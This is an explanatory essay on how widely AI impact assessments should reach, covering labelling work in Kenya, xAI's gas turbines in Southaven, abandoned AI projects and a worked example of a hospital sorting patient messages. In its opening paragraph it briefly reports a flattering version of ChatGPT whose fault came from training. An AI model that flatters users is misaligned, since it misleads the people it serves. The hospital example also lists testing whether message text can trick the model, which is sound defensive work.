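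Some people who emphasise use want less assessment. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, argues that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how to make hammers. Stoica (2026) makes a similar comparison with people in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. These analogies work best for deliberate crimes. They fit the flattering version of ChatGPT badly, because its users had done nothing wrong and OpenAI's training caused the fault.

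### Harm from building AI

AI can also harm people who never use it and about whom it makes no decisions. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, argue that assessments concentrate on harm to individuals once a system is in use and largely overlook mining, badly paid data work, and the energy used in training. A system could therefore pass all the usual checks and still depend on practices most people would consider wrong.

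Thomas and colleagues mention that AI companies outsource data labelling to Kenya. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that the outsourcing company Sama had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label passages describing sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. Some workers said the job had traumatised them. Sama had ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, so this arrangement was over before the public heard of it.

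An assessor testing ChatGPT would have counted the filter as a safety improvement, which it was for users. To find the harm to workers, an assessor had to ask who would read the passages, for how long, at what pay and with what support. OpenAI and Sama could have asked this before the work began, since they knew what the passages contained. Weidinger and colleagues already include such workers in their human interaction layer and suggest surveys and interviews.

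The data-centre case also involves xAI, whose Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, gets power from gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines between August and December 2025 without the required air permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). By April there were at least 27 turbines.

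The NAACP says the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged figure at more than 5,000 tons, so the amount is unclear. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for one violation.

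xAI says it relied on Mississippi's environmental regulator, which told the company in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt. They stood on trailers, so the regulator considered them mobile, and each was due to stay for less than a year. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources and refused to dismiss the case. Her ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes, and the case is going ahead.

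An assessment of Grok's effects on its users would not have covered the people breathing the air in Southaven. It makes more sense to assess pollution from a data centre's turbines once for the whole site, before construction, as an air permit normally requires, than to include it in every AI impact assessment. If ten models shared a data centre, ten assessors would each have to decide how much of the smog to attribute to their model, and possibly none of them would have any say over the turbines. The problem in Southaven seems to have been an exemption from environmental rules rather than a gap in AI rules.

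Thomas and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that making laptops and running search engines cause many of the same harms, and they want AI companies to adapt the checks that other industries use on their suppliers. *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies* sets out a more ambitious method. It divides a data centre's life into construction, installation, operation and decommissioning. At each phase, analysts ask who contributes, what they use and whom this affects, and repeat the questions for every supplier. They might trace a computer chip back to a copper mine, and the mine's dust to a farmer's fields. The method can uncover harm to people the company has never heard of, but there is no obvious point at which analysts should stop tracing suppliers and effects.

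### Objections to a wide scope

Cost and delay are obvious objections to broad assessments. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, support such assessments but accept that they take time, labour and money that competing companies may not want to spend. a16z warns that complicated rules burden small developers most.

Most of the checks that organisations skipped in the earlier cases were cheap. Assessors can also limit the expense by examining dangerous uses closely and others briefly, or by assessing similar uses together. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports that some companies already group similar uses, although there is little guidance on what counts as similar. A hospital might use one model to sort both billing questions and descriptions of symptoms. The software would be nearly identical, but a mistake would delay a refund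 in one case and treatment in the other, so the hospital should assess the two uses separately.

Companies that assess themselves may treat the assessment as paperwork. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, argued in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that the profit motive and fear of liability would weaken any duty to think about harm early. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues pointed out in the same year that assessors help define what counts as an impact, so a report may measure something other than the harm people experience.

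Selbst still saw value in the duty, because the records would help lawmakers learn how companies make decisions. Katzman and colleagues likewise say that even a superficial assessment leaves a record for investigators. They would judge whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable by examining how the team had looked for it, and would hold developers liable if they had skipped steps or done them badly. There is no agreed standard yet for judging how well a team looked. Liability could also backfire by encouraging companies to write less down.

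When many organisations share the duty to assess, each may leave it to the others. A model-only scheme avoids this, because the developer guarantees the model and answers for it if the guarantee fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think this helps explain the idea's popularity, and they admit that responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy" without it. Weidinger and colleagues would give each layer to whoever is best placed to assess it, as in the table above. That works fairly well for the first two layers, but "governments and independent specialists" is too vague for the third, because no particular official has to start work. A narrow scheme, however, can put the whole blame on one person. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the car's operator, although Uber's managers had left her as the last safeguard.

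A developer cannot see, let alone assess, every use of a general-purpose model. It can choose some likely uses, starting with the dangerous ones, and trace step by step what a user would do, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest. Developers that host their own models can also look for misuse in users' requests. Reviewing requests afterwards is easier than judging each one as it comes in, because investigators can examine hundreds from the same account.

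A developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download can no longer see how others use the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that such models come with a safety card listing known failures and untested uses. Anyone who retrained and redistributed the model would have to update the card with new evaluations. The card would help careful users but do little to stop malicious ones.

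In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects all early assessment. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. An assessment at the design stage may therefore be mostly guesswork, and a later one may come when nobody is willing to change anything.

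Katzman and colleagues reply that the aim is to be ready for harm, which doesn't require accurate predictions. They imagine the US Department of Veterans Affairs offering a chatbot to veterans who are waiting for a counsellor. Although nobody can know whether veterans will depend on it, or whether officials will cite its popularity as a reason to cut counselling, the department can decide beforehand to track how many veterans still see a counsellor and commit to not using the chatbot to save money. If the department acts on the assessment's warning and the harm never happens, the assessment has succeeded even though its forecast was wrong.

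The dilemma is also worse for decisions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI restored an earlier version of ChatGPT in about a day, whereas a developer that has published a model cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. Organisations should therefore do the most work in advance on decisions they can't reverse, and can rely more on small trials and monitoring for the rest.

### What companies can learn from their suppliers

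If developers and deployers divide the work of assessment, they need to exchange information. Berrick's report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, found that many companies had trouble getting the information they needed from the suppliers of their models and systems. The report draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies in 2024.

Some suppliers kept information secret for commercial reasons. Others could not provide it, because their training data were too large to describe in detail or because they did not fully understand how their own model worked. Sometimes the customer was talking to a salesperson or lawyer who lacked the technical knowledge. A customer might also buy from a software vendor that had never received the information from the model's developer.

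Several companies said suppliers had become more open in recent years. One recommended pointing out to suppliers the legal obligations and the risk to their reputation. A bank can say that its regulator expects it to ask, but customers in many other industries can't. Berrick also found that companies may examine well-known suppliers less closely. That saves time, but a fault in a popular model affects more people.

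These findings come from companies that chose to take part, many of them members of the forum, so these companies probably take the subject more seriously than most. They described what they do, but Berrick did not test whether it prevented harm. Most said they considered unintended as well as intended uses, and many assessed a system several times. But many found it hard to anticipate every risk, or to tell whether they had reduced a risk enough.

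### Why organisations abandon AI projects

An impact assessment is supposed to be able to stop a project, but there is little evidence of how often this happens before release. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. Organisations had abandoned 85% of these only after deployment. To learn about earlier decisions, they also surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned.

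The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason. Most cases had more than one.

| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or privacy | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff, experts or others | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
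| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of money, time, computing power or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

The paper's text gives slightly different counts for some incidents, but the pattern is the same. Ethical concerns dominate the public cases, as expected in a database of controversies. In the survey, organisations mostly abandoned a project because it did not work, cost too much or no longer suited them. The survey is too small to show how common each reason is, but it suggests that the public record is misleading about how projects end.

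Practical questions can also prevent harm. One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations but could not measure them directly. It might have used a list of vessels linked to illegal fishing as a stand-in, but dropped the project during problem formulation. The developers of the care-management score, by contrast, accepted a stand-in and built the model.

Few respondents had a formal process for deciding whether to build a system at all. In one case, a practitioner warned a client that a system to extract details from leases might invent information, but the client preferred a solution that used AI. Chappidi and Singh also found that organisations often revive abandoned systems, as Uber did when it left Tempe and later resumed testing in Pittsburgh. It makes sense to keep the assessment of a cancelled project and record what would have to change before anyone restarts it.

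### An example: sorting patients' messages

A hospital might receive 1,000 messages a day from patients through its website, about 20 of them urgent. It might want a general-purpose language model to mark the urgent ones so that nurses read them first. Neither the developer nor the hospital could do the whole assessment alone. The developer did not build the model for this purpose and has no contact with the patients, and the hospital has no access to the training data.

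| | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses before use | How often the model overlooks signs of an emergency, in each language; whether text in a message can trick it; whether it reveals private data | Who sends messages and in which languages; how long a wrongly sorted message waits; whether nurses notice mistakes |
| Tells the other | The version tested, error rates, known failures, uses it has not tested, planned changes | The intended use, the languages needed, serious mistakes with patients' details removed |
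| Watches during use | Faults that several customers report; changes in performance between versions | Missed emergencies, differences between groups of patients, nurses' workload |

If the hospital buys the model through a software vendor, its contract should require the vendor to pass this information on in both directions.

The developer's error rate doesn't tell the hospital how much harm to expect. Let *u* be the number of urgent messages a day, *r* the share that the model recognises, and *t* the average number of hours a missed message waits. The total delay each day is

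*D* = *u*(1 − *r*)*t*

Suppose the developer reports that the model recognises 95% of urgent messages in English and 80% in Spanish. Two hospitals, Hillview and Riverside, use it.

| | Hillview | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages a day | 20 in English | 10 in English, 10 in Spanish |
| Missed by the model | 1 | 2.5 on average |
| Average wait for a missed message | 48 hours | 4 hours |
| Total delay a day | 48 hours | 10 hours |

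The model makes more mistakes at Riverside, but they cause much less delay because nurses there read ordinary messages sooner. Only the hospital can discover this, but the developer's figures still matter because they show that Spanish speakers bear eight of Riverside's ten hours of delay. Four hours may be too long for someone having a heart attack, so both hospitals need to tell patients to phone emergency services instead of writing.

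Three events should make the hospital repeat its assessment:

1. **The model changes.** The hospital may not control this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification. The developer should announce a new version in advance and keep the old one available while the hospital tests the replacement.
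2. **The system gets a new task.** If it starts answering patients as well as sorting their messages, a mistake could tell someone with a serious illness to stay at home. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mainly about far larger dangers, makes the same point about systems that gain more powerful tools after an assessment.
3. **The patients change.** If the hospital opens a children's clinic, parents will describe symptoms on behalf of babies, and tests on adults' messages will say little about how well the model sorts theirs.

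The hospital could test a new version on old messages that nurses have already agreed are urgent or not urgent. A random sample of 500 would contain only about ten urgent ones, too few to reveal anything but a drastic change. The hospital should instead save 200 urgent messages, which would take about ten days to collect. If the old version missed 10 of them and the new one missed 25, the hospital would have good reason to postpone the switch.

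Assessing only the model or the system in use leaves out the people who labelled the training data and those who live near the developer's data centre. A hospital buying the system can ask about both groups before it signs a contract, but a single customer has little influence over a large developer and can't inspect a labelling office in another country. A national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals could demand answers, and labour and environmental inspectors could check those answers on site.
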